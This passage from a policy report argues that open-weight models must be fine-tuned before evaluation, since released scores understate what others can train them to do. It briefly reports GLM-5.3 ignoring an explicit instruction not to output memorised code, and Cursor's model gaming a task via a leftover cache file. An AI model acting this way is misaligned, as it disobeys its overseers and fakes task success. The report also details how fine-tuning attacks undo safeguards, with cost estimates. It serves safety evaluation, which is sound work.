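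Excluding the failed run, the measurements of the gap agree well. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found 21.4%, the Japanese institute 17.5% and then 21.0%, and Z.ai 24.4%. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of the rival Chinese model Kimi K3, put GLM-5.2 at 24%. For GLM-5.3, the Japanese institute found 52.1%, Z.ai 54.4% and CAISI about 61%. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made one. The lowest score for GLM-5.3 is almost 28 points above the highest score for GLM-5.2.

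Estimates of the lag are consistent with this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. This lag is no shorter than AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, although the two estimates use different sets of tests. Open-weight models kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, and in this case Z.ai did so without a new base model.

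High scores have not yet led to visible harm. Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak evidence about capability, since an attacker who runs the model privately has no reason to announce it, but it bears on how worrying a given score should be.

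### How far the comparison carries over to outsiders

Z.ai knows its own model better than anyone else does, and it already had a working training recipe, a stock of environments and engineers who had just used both. It hasn't disclosed what the additional training cost or what data it used. The work may have taken longer than the two months between the announcements, because Z.ai could have started before it released GLM-5.2.

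There is also some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 was trained from GLM-5.2. The DeepLearning.AI article describes it as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2. The card describes them only as sharing a base model, which would also be true if Z.ai had gone back to that base and repeated the post-training with better data. An outsider has to start from whatever the developer published. If some of GLM-5.2's post-training interfered with the new skills, Z.ai could leave it out, while an outsider might have to undo it.

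Size is a more practical obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, and training needs several times as much memory as running the model. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions but only 3 fine-tuned ones. People who train a model for attacks probably wouldn't list it there, but judging by these counts, far more people seem able or inclined to run a model of this size than to train it.

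Some of the measured gain may also come from memorisation. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of the official GLM-5.3 release by the AI security company Irregular. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In another test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, since a model that has memorised the original can spot what has changed.

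Using memorised code broke no rule in those tests. In a separate set, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A score based only on correct answers would count these answers as successes. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so the problem isn't unique to GLM-5.3.

The vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are public, and both models' training data may have described them. Because the two share a base model, anything learned in pre-training was available to both, which makes the gap between their scores more trustworthy than either score alone. But the new post-training data could have included material on V8 or trained the model to make better use of what it had memorized. A memorized exploit works as well as a new one for an attacker targeting unpatched software with a published flaw,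 but it is much weaker evidence that the model can exploit a flaw nobody has seen before.

### Gains by groups with smaller budgets

Independent groups have trained much smaller open-weight models into agents and published what they spent. In July 2025, the Agentica project and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, which learned from verified task completion alone. They started with Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, and used reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 23% to 42.2%.

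The training took six days on 64 H100 chips, or 9,216 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about $23,000, not counting salaries, failed runs or the ordinary computers that run the tests. The group then ran the trained agent 16 times on each issue and used other models and tests to choose among the attempts, which raised the score to 59%. This improvement required no change to DeepSWE's weights, but it still counts towards the ceiling C(B).

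*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chat model with 72 billion parameters that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified before further training. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised this to 20%, and reinforcement learning on roughly 7,000 software tasks then raised it to 39%. An evaluator who stopped after supervised fine-tuning would have measured a gain of 9 percentage points, when a gain of at least 28 was possible.

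Hahm and colleagues, whose experiments are described above for their effect on refusals, also measured how much further training improved agentic performance. The small chat models they tested, along with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, most closely match the case of a developer releasing a tool-like model. Their largest gain was 50 points, for an older and far smaller relative of GLM-5.2. This is more than any gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in the table below.

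### Why the gaps differ

The table lists these cases. Its last column divides each gain by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as removing half of the failures. For ExploitBench, the failures are the capabilities the model missed before further training.

| Starting model | Further training | Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
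| GLM-5.2 | By Z.ai; cost and data undisclosed | ExploitBench (Z.ai's figures) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 30.0 | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | Same | ExploitBench (Japanese institute, corrected run) | 21.0% | 52.1% | 31.1 | 39% |
| GLM-5.2 | Same | CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 7.3 | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Same | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | 7.2 | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | Same | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 23.7 | 25% |
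| GLM-5.2 | Same | AutomationBench | 26.2% | 48.2% | 22.0 | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | Same | Agents' Last Exam | 23.8% | 28.5% | 4.7 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE: about 4,500 tasks, 9,216 chip-hours | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% | 19 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Own successful attempts, then about 7,000 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 11% | 39% | 28 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recordings of harmless web work | Web tasks | 2.4% | 22.4% | 20.0 | 20% |
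| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Recordings of harmless web work | Web tasks | 3.0% | 7.3% | 4.3 | 4% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Recordings of harmless code-based work | Household tasks | 22.6% | 72.6% | 50.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recordings of harmless code-based work | Household tasks | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0 | 0% |

A good deal of the variation in gains comes from how much room each test left for improvement. GLM-5.3 gained three times as many points on Terminal-Bench 3.0 as on version 2.1, but it eliminated a larger share of the failures on version 2.1, where few remained. The share of failures eliminated is between 25% and 40% in six of the seven GLM-5.2 rows. A small gain in percentage points can therefore mean only that the test was too easy to show the improvement. An evaluator who used only CyberGym would have seen a 7-point rise and missed the change on ExploitBench.

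Task length has a similar effect, because failures compound over many steps. If every task on a hard benchmark took 100 independent steps, a score of 4.6% would correspond to a failure rate of about 3% per step, and 28.3% to about 1.3%. On ten-step tasks, the same improvement would raise the score from 74% to 88%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same training can look like a modest gain on short tasks and a sixfold gain on long ones.

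Prior agentic training should shrink the gap, since the first round of training picks up the easiest improvements, such as sending commands in the right format. The Qwen models fit this pattern loosely. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct started at 11% and gained 28 points, while the newer Qwen3-32B started at 23% and gained 19. But the two projects also differed in model size, data and method, any of which could have contributed to the difference. In Hahm and colleagues' household tasks, which used the same training recipe for both models, the model that started at 71.8% gained nothing, and the one that started at 22.6% ended slightly ahead of it.

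This explanation does not fully account for GLM-5.2, which had been through a great deal of agentic training and still had 30 points to gain on ExploitBench, apparently because that training had included little of that type of work. The remaining gain depends on prior training on the task in question, so a strong score on software repair is poor evidence that a model has little left to gain in security.

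Some tasks are also easier to train for than others. Writing exploits suits reinforcement learning as well as repairing software does, because a computer can check whether an exploit runs. But OpenAI found only a small gain in cyber capability when it trained gpt-oss for such tasks, so having checkable results doesn't guarantee a large gain. On web tasks, training on the same recordings raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 20 points but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's by only 4. The two models are similar in size and started with nearly the same score, so an evaluator could not have predicted from the starting scores which would gain more.

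## Whether a test of non-agency means anything without fine-tuning

Suppose a developer puts a chat model into a scaffold, sees it complete 4% of a set of agent tasks, and publishes the weights with a statement that the model is not an agent. The case for rejecting that statement has five premises:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can train them.
2. Some of the people who hold them will want an agent.
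3. Training a model into an agent costs far less than building the model.
4. The score of the shipped model does not reliably indicate its score after training.
5. A release decision should rest on what the model will become in other people's hands.

If all five premises are true, testing only the shipped model cannot certify that the release is non-agentic. The objections below do not defeat this argument, though the premise about cost holds better for modest agents than for excellent ones.

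### Anyone who holds the weights can train them

A developer might try to produce weights that resist further training. Casper and colleagues reviewed the methods for this and found that the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outside teams attacked them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, and they target narrow areas, such as knowledge of dangerous biology. A defence against agency would have to stop people from teaching the model to use tools and finish long tasks, which many legitimate users want to do.

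Size is a more serious obstacle, as the small number of fine-tuned GLM-5.3 versions suggests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

But an outsider can fine-tune a model on another company's machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines put the full weights of its Inkling model on Hugging Face and immediately offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, its customisation service. Cursor, which makes a code editor, further trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor did this on a reinforcement learning platform hosted by Fireworks AI, according to a statement by the model's developer,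 Moonshot (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A hosting company can turn a customer away, but a customer who has the weights can take them to another provider.

### Some holders will want an agent

Cursor wanted a coding agent, so it trained one from one of Moonshot's models, and Moonshot congratulated it on the result. But an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

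Still, most people run a model without modifying it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. If nearly all users are ordinary users, the model's default behaviour will determine most of what happens. Accidents, such as an agent deleting files its user meant to keep, can happen on anyone's computer, so their number depends on the version most people run. So does the amount of casual misuse by people who give up after the first refusal.

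This is a good reason to test the shipped model, but it does not justify the claim of non-agency, because ordinary users can also download what the other groups produce. Tse and colleagues make this point about safeguards, which one capable team can remove before republishing the model for everyone else. A team that trains a chat model into an agent can republish it in the same way, so the number of people able to do the training does not limit how many can use the result.

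Another reason to doubt that anyone will fine-tune a weaker chat model into an agent is that they can already download GLM-5.3, which works as one without further training. Releasing the chat model may well add little risk for that reason. But this would be true whatever the chat model scored, so it doesn't support the test.

### Training an agent costs far less than building the model

Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks with eight GPUs. After a warm-up stage and 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model completed 84% to 97% of tasks in unfamiliar settings, depending on the type of warm-up.

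However, outsiders may lack the training environments rather than the chips. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first agent trained from Kimi K2.5, gives as much attention to the environments as to the model. Each attempt at a task ran on its own virtual machine with a full set of development tools, and the training job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Very few outsiders could build a platform like Cursor's, which can manage hundreds of thousands of these virtual machines in each cluster and start more than 500 a second.

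Skill may be scarce too, and AI help does not yet fully replace it. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gave AI agents up to ten hours to post-train a model by any method. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and almost none tried reinforcement learning. Newer agents do better on this benchmark, so the finding may already understate what agents can do.

In one case, the additional training may even have used more computing power than the original model's training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's statement that 85% of the compute budget for its next model, also based on Kimi K2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used five to six times as much computing power as Moonshot.

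Cursor was trying to match the best closed models, though, and the premise only requires a usable agent. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some idea of how much more compute a more capable model needs. The study trained models of 20 million to 680 million parameters to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For the smallest model, the best share for reinforcement learning was 5% at the lowest budgets and 32% at the highest. These models are tiny, but the result suggests that a little reinforcement learning produces large gains at first and that further gains take a growing share of the total compute.

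Environments are also getting easier to produce. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the original tests pass again. Anyone with a well-tested program can generate tasks this way, but the tasks need monitoring. Cursor's model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, which was not the skill the task was meant to teach.

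The premise is therefore sound for a modest agent but doubtful for one that rivals the best agents. Whether it holds for a particular release depends on the fine-tuning budget and on how capable an agent must be to warrant concern.

### The shipped score does not reliably indicate the trained score

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineering work. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on it, the lowest of the ten models in Cursor's comparison. After Cursor trained it, it scored 61.3%, second only to GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. It also overtook GLM-5, another open-weight model, which scored 42.7%.

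Some of that gain comes from training the model with the same tools and on the same kind of work as the test. Scores on public benchmarks improved less. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to more programming languages, the score rose from 65.1% to 73.7% in Cursor's scaffold, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for the original model in its own set-up. An evaluator with only the original scores could not have predicted which score would rise by 25 points and which would barely change. Z.ai's gains with GLM-5.3 were just as uneven.

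Standard knowledge tests of a pretrained model do not reliably predict its performance after fine-tuning. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found only a weak correlation between pretrained models' accuracy on such tests and their later scores on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions, after instruction tuning.

A critic could answer that models that do well before fine-tuning usually do well after it. *No Second Run* (2026) compared checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pre-training. Their ranking by score partly matched their ranking by potential for further training, but not closely enough for one to replace the other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, at small budgets, extra reinforcement learning could not make up for weaker pre-training. Training can also make rankings more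 consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems until they were trained before testing.

A certificate of non-agency is a claim about how high a model's score can go, so an evaluator needs to know how much fine-tuning can raise the score, which rank order doesn't show. Suppose two models score 4% and 12% as shipped, and the same training raises them to 30% and 45%. The shipped scores would have predicted the order after training, but both models have become usable agents.

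### A release decision should rest on what others will make of the model

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, but Cursor chose the tasks, paid for the training and sells the product. If the product did harm, it would seem odd to blame Moonshot alone. Similarly, under European rules as Tse and colleagues describe them, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But they consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

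A developer can be free of blame for a harm and still have good reason to expect it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how evaluators test one model while other people produce a series of derivatives from it, with nothing to ensure that anyone evaluates those derivatives before use. Publishing the weights is the last decision that covers all the derivatives, and nobody can reverse it. Developers also take credit for what other people build. In its statement, Moonshot called Cursor's work part of "the open model ecosystem we love to support". A developer that counts derivatives among the benefits of a release should also count them among its risks.

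A developer's responsibility does have to end somewhere, and an attacker budget sets a reasonable limit. The released weights account for nearly all of the result when an outsider spends a thousandth of the original model's cost, but most of the result has little to do with them when the outsider spends several times the original cost, as Cursor may have done with Composer 2.5.

### Closed models that offer fine-tuning

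The argument for fine-tuning a model before testing it doesn't apply if a company keeps the weights and offers no fine-tuning, unless someone steals the weights. But some companies let customers fine-tune models without giving them the weights. The two closed models that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned gained about 30 points on household tasks, so their scores before fine-tuning were no better a guide to their scores afterward than those of open-weight models.

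A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can correct its mistakes. MAIAM describes an attack through such a service as detectable and revocable, and the same attack on open weights as neither. "Detectable" may be too optimistic when the concern is agency, because recordings of someone booking flights or fixing spreadsheet bugs are harmless in themselves and would not look suspicious. Casper and colleagues also list detecting deliberately disguised training data as an open problem. The company's advantage lies more in what it can do after training, when it can test each customised model before the customer uses it, monitor what the model does and close the account. It can also decide which training methods to offer and how much training to sell, so it partly sets the attacker budget. Thinking Machines sets few limits of this sort, since Tinker customers can supply their own data, training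 loops and loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise).

A developer could offer a fine-tuning service for a few months before publishing the weights, to find out what people would do with them. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer would not want to restrict the training data, because the aim is to observe realistic misuse, and that malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data. This seems optimistic if customers know the weights will be released, because someone with serious plans could wait and train in private.

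### Changing the weights compared with prompting

If the argument is right, evaluators who alter a model should find things that evaluators who only prompt it miss. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to make the model forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another group had published, for a total of 65 models.

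They then ran 11 attacks on each model. Five searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. The other six changed the model itself by disturbing its internal signals, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it for at most 16 steps.

The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. Unlearning lowered the score to between 24% and 32% in the best version from each method. Prompting raised it only to between 27% and 39%, so an evaluator who tried nothing else would have judged most of the methods a success. Tampering raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth reached only 36%, but that method had badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. The method with the best overall rating went from 26% to 28% under the best prompting attack and to 66% under the best tampering attack.

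The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompting attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompting attack that most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks help predict the worst that prompting could do. Predictions from four prompting attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the worst case, and this rose to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%, a modest but useful gain. In a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning was again generally stronger than prompting, but the sample was too small to show a reliable correlation between the two.

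All of these models derive from one small model, and the main test used multiple-choice questions instead of agent tasks. The knowledge had also been in the model before unlearning suppressed it, and restoring knowledge is probably easier than teaching a new skill. The study is therefore strong evidence that prompting can miss a great deal, but weak evidence about how much training would improve agentic skill. The results also give a reason not to rely on fine-tuning alone, because on the original model, which had nothing to restore, the best prompting attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%.

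Che and colleagues recommend using fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what prompting could achieve. That makes sense for a closed model, whose attackers can only prompt. Attackers with open weights can also train the model, and for far more than 16 steps, so the same result is again only a lower bound on what they could achieve. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour, but for an open-weight model it is more accurately described as raising the lower bound.

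### What Casper and colleagues ask of evaluators

Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluators must test open-weight models under tampering to fully assess their risks. No standard procedure for this exists, so they present much of their advice as open research problems.

They want evaluators to try more than fine-tuning. Other people can prune a model's weights, store them at lower precision, steer its activations or merge it with another model, and safeguards that withstand one kind of change can fail against another. For a test of agency, merging may be the most relevant addition, since someone could combine a chat model with a closely related model that already works as an agent.

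Evaluators cannot try every version of fine-tuning, so Casper and colleagues call for large comparisons to find out which attacks a test needs and which are redundant. They also note that researchers measure the effort of an attack in tokens, steps, computing power or labour, which makes results hard to compare. A defence that survives thousands of steps may have withstood only minutes of training costing tens of dollars. They leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining training data would hold an attacker back. For agency, where the data consists largely of environments and recordings of work, that difficulty could matter more than the price of the run.

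Few developers report doing any of this. Casper and colleagues looked at ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and found tampering tests in the documentation of only one, gpt-oss, though the other developers may have run tests without reporting them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. One family was evaluated with all four of the practices the paper proposes, and most were evaluated with none.

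Thinking Machines has since fine-tuned versions of its two Inkling models to comply with harmful requests. It found that they gave no new help with weapons or cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This tested what the models could do once they stopped refusing, but it provides little evidence of what they could do if they were trained to be better agents.

### What an untuned test can still support

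A high score without fine-tuning is enough to show that a model is agentic. A released model that completes 60% of a set of agent tasks has a ceiling of at least 60% at any fine-tuning budget. A low score can be good evidence of how the model behaves for people who run it unmodified, as long as the evaluators used the tools and scaffolds those people are likely to use. That covers many accidents and much casual misuse. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, a low score after thorough prompting and scaffolding is evidence about nearly everything they can do with it. Evaluators who fine-tune a model also need its untuned score to calculate the elicitation gap.

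The developer whose chat model scored 4% could therefore accurately report the score and the test set-up, say that people who use the unmodified model in a similar way should expect similar behaviour, and disclose that nobody had tried to train the model into an agent. Calling the release "non-agentic" without those details would lead readers to think the developer had tested how agentic the model could become with fine-tuning.

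## How large an attacker budget to assume

When evaluators fine-tune a model before its release, the score they report depends on how much fine-tuning they do. They therefore have to choose an attacker budget B before they can estimate the capability ceiling C(B). Published tests have used budgets that differ by a factor of more than 5,000, partly because evaluators have not agreed on whose resources to imitate.

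### What a budget consists of

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Training a model into an agent takes slightly different resources: computing power, data and training environments, skill, calendar time, and access to stronger models that can act as teachers. Two groups with $50,000 each can get very different results if only one has the other resources.

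Computing power is the easiest of these to price. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) assumes that an adversary divides it between adapting an agent and running it. The study began with an agent that solved 58% of a set of security puzzles in a single attempt. Eight hours on one H100 chip, about $22 at a recent price, were enough to improve the agent significantly, especially in environments where it could start again after a failure.

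More computing power does not make up for missing data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, had OpenAI's resources when they fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks, but they list their small and incomplete training sets as a limitation. They had many cryptography puzzles but no real examples of zero-days (software flaws not yet known to the software's makers). They also note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

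Giving a model the right documents can sometimes replace training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the pre-training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. Even long fine-tuning on the subject gave the models little of the missing knowledge. But they answered questions well without any fine-tuning when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

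An attacker with skill or persistence can turn a failed attempt into a successful one at little extra cost. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the published tests of TAR, a method meant to stop a model from relearning hazardous biology. TAR's developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack raised the model's accuracy from about 25%, the level expected from guessing, to more than 60%.

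They also got more consistent results with a widely used public training library than with the developers' own code, so standard software supplies some of the skill an attacker needs. An evaluator who runs each attack only once assumes that the attacker won't try again after a failure.

Calendar time matters because reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, each starting from the model the previous one produced, so doubling the number of chips will not always halve the time needed. Evaluators usually have much less time than outsiders. Before gpt-oss was released, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing it. OpenAI's guidelines limited the review to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. People who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 have now had it for more than a year.

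Wallace and colleagues also had good teacher models: they used OpenAI's o3 to write some of the training examples and collected successful attempts from an unreleased predecessor of o3. An outsider could have paid to use o3 but not its predecessor. Today, someone training a weaker chat model can download GLM-5.3 and use it as a teacher. An attacker needs to budget less for a teacher whenever someone publishes a better model.

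The safe industry combines several of these resources in a single rating. Qi and colleagues give the example of TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable statement for a model might read: "Three experienced engineers spent eight weeks and $50,000 of computing time, using public data and GLM-5.3 as a teacher, and reached a score of 31%." A reader could then judge which outsiders have more resources than that.

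### Budgets in published tests

Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of, for example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but who cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This description covers more of the budget than most, but it is imprecise. Seven figures could mean anything from $1 million to nearly $10 million, and the paper does not quantify how much data the adversary could collect. METR had asked OpenAI to clarify what computing power, expertise and data it assumed low-resource actors would have, but an adversary who can spend millions of dollars on GPU hours is hardly a low-resource actor.

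Studies of durable safeguards usually measure an attacker's budget in training steps instead of dollars. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of examples. O'Brien and colleagues compared their longest attack with those in ten earlier papers, including the paper by Qi and colleagues and the tampering study by Che and colleagues described above. The number of examples in the table is an upper limit, calculated by multiplying the largest number of steps by the largest batch size.

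| Test | Most training steps | Examples processed, at most | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 1,024 | Not in the comparison |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64,000 | Not in the comparison |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 160,000 | 34 chip-hours, or about $180 |
| Wallace and colleagues | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $1 million to $10 million assumed |

The number of training steps is a poor measure of effort because the number of examples per step varies. Łucki and colleagues, whose paper is also in the comparison, trained for up to 3,000 steps, three times as many as Qi and colleagues. But they processed one example per step, so they used at most 3,000 examples, less than a twentieth of the 64,000 that Qi and colleagues used.

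The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* was also cheaper than it sounds, taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The cloud company Nebius has charged $5.40 an hour for an H200 since October 1, 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news item. At that price the attack would cost about $184. Training the original model took about 15,600 chip-hours, so the attack used roughly 0.2% as many.

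This was still the most demanding test of its type for a model of that size, and the filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards had. The result shows that removing knowledge before training increases the fine-tuning needed to restore it, but not that the amount needed is beyond a funded group, or even a determined student. Training DeepSWE, a software agent built from Qwen3-32B, took about 270 times as many chip-hours as this test.

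### What the money buys

The price of renting an H100 depends on the buyer and the terms. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Nebius charges $4.50 an hour on demand. The table uses the lowest and highest of these prices, $2.74 and $4.50.

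| Budget | Chip-hours at $2.74 | Chip-hours at $4.50 | What the lower price would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 365 | 222 | 8 chips for almost 2 days |
| $50,000 | 18,200 | 11,100 | About 2 training runs the size of DeepSWE's |
| $1 million | 365,000 | 222,000 | 1,000 chips for about 15 days |
| $50 million | 18.2 million | 11.1 million | 10,000 chips for about 76 days |

A hobbyist or a student could spend $1,000. That would pay for about five fine-tuning runs like the longest in *Deep Ignorance*, and five attempts were enough for Qi and colleagues to overturn a published result. Zhang cites a security classification by the research organisation RAND that describes a slightly richer attacker who works alone and has professional skills, personal equipment, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

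A university group, a small company, a criminal gang or some individuals could raise $50,000. Likely attackers with $1 million include funded start-ups, larger criminal organisations, research institutes and government agencies. Magic, a company that develops coding models, assumed in its safety policy that an attacker would have $1 million for computing, three months and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Only large companies, governments and a few very well-funded start-ups could spend $50 million, and many of them could train a useful model of their own.

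These sums cover only chips. Salaries, data and failed experiments cost extra, and chips may not be available at the listed price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip and that customers who already had chips were keeping them despite price rises. A company with a long contract could start training the same day, while an outsider with the same budget might have to wait.

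### Whose budget to assume

One option is to assume the budget of a typical misuser. If most people who would misuse a model have little money and lose interest quickly, a $1,000 test covers most of them and gives a fair idea of what to expect soon after release. It also avoids holding back a useful model because of something only a handful of people could do. Qi and colleagues distinguish this average-case view of safety from the worst-case view common in security, where one successful attacker may be enough to cause the harm. A typical misuser's budget is a poor choice when the possible harm is severe, because the total damage may depend on a few unusual people.

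Evaluators who take the worst-case view imitate the best-funded plausible misuser. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning, rather than by what it can do as released.

A hostile government with $50 million is a plausible attacker, but if it can train a comparable model itself, the release gives it little that it could not get anyway. This suggests capping B at the point where an attacker could do as well by training a model from scratch. OpenAI's assumed adversary falls just below that limit, with enough money for substantial further training but not enough to build gpt-oss. The release probably makes the largest difference to attackers in that position.

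Neither approach properly accounts for people who mean no harm. In a footnote to its review, METR says that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and then releases the new weights. This would have been outside the threat model, even though the start-up might have accidentally increased the model's dangerous abilities. Anyone could then download the retrained model without paying for the training.

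This leads to a third principle, which is to assume the budget of the best-funded party who would publish the result. Suppose that a publisher spends Bₚ on a training procedure Tₚ and releases the new model. A misuser then spends Bₘ on further training Tₘ. In any set-up h,

S(Tₘ(Tₚ(M₀)), h) ≤ C(Bₚ + Bₘ)

If the publisher spends $5 million and the misuser $20,000, the relevant budget is $5.02 million, even though the misuser could never have raised that much. The result will usually fall below the ceiling for that budget because the publisher chose most of the training for its own purposes.

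Such publishers already exist. The groups behind DeepSWE released their agent, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so the best-funded publisher may be the original developer. Wallace and colleagues cite several publicly available "uncensored" versions of existing models, including one that the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1. Cursor probably spent a lot on its coding agents, but under this principle its budget counts only if it or a similar company would publish the weights.

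The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that developers cannot rely on the biology start-up to run its own tests. If they could, a developer could reasonably argue that testing is the start-up's responsibility, because the start-up makes its own decision to publish.

The publisher's budget seems the best one to use for agentic capability. Many companies and attackers want the same general skills, such as using tools well and finishing long jobs, so a publisher's ordinary commercial training would cover much of the training an attacker would otherwise have to do. Evaluators can also look at what publishers have spent instead of guessing how much money attackers have. DeepSWE suggests at least tens of thousands of dollars in computing time for a model the size of Qwen3-32B, and training a model the size of GLM-5.2 would probably cost far more.

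The overlap is smaller for training aimed specifically at dangerous tasks, because few legitimate companies would do such training and publish the result. For this kind of training, the best-funded plausible misuser is the better guide to the budget, with the added assumption that this person starts from the best published version of the model rather than the original.

### How costs change after release

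Weights stay available for years, while methods and prices change. Suppose that the cost of reaching a given score halves every h months. A result that costs K₀ at release will then cost

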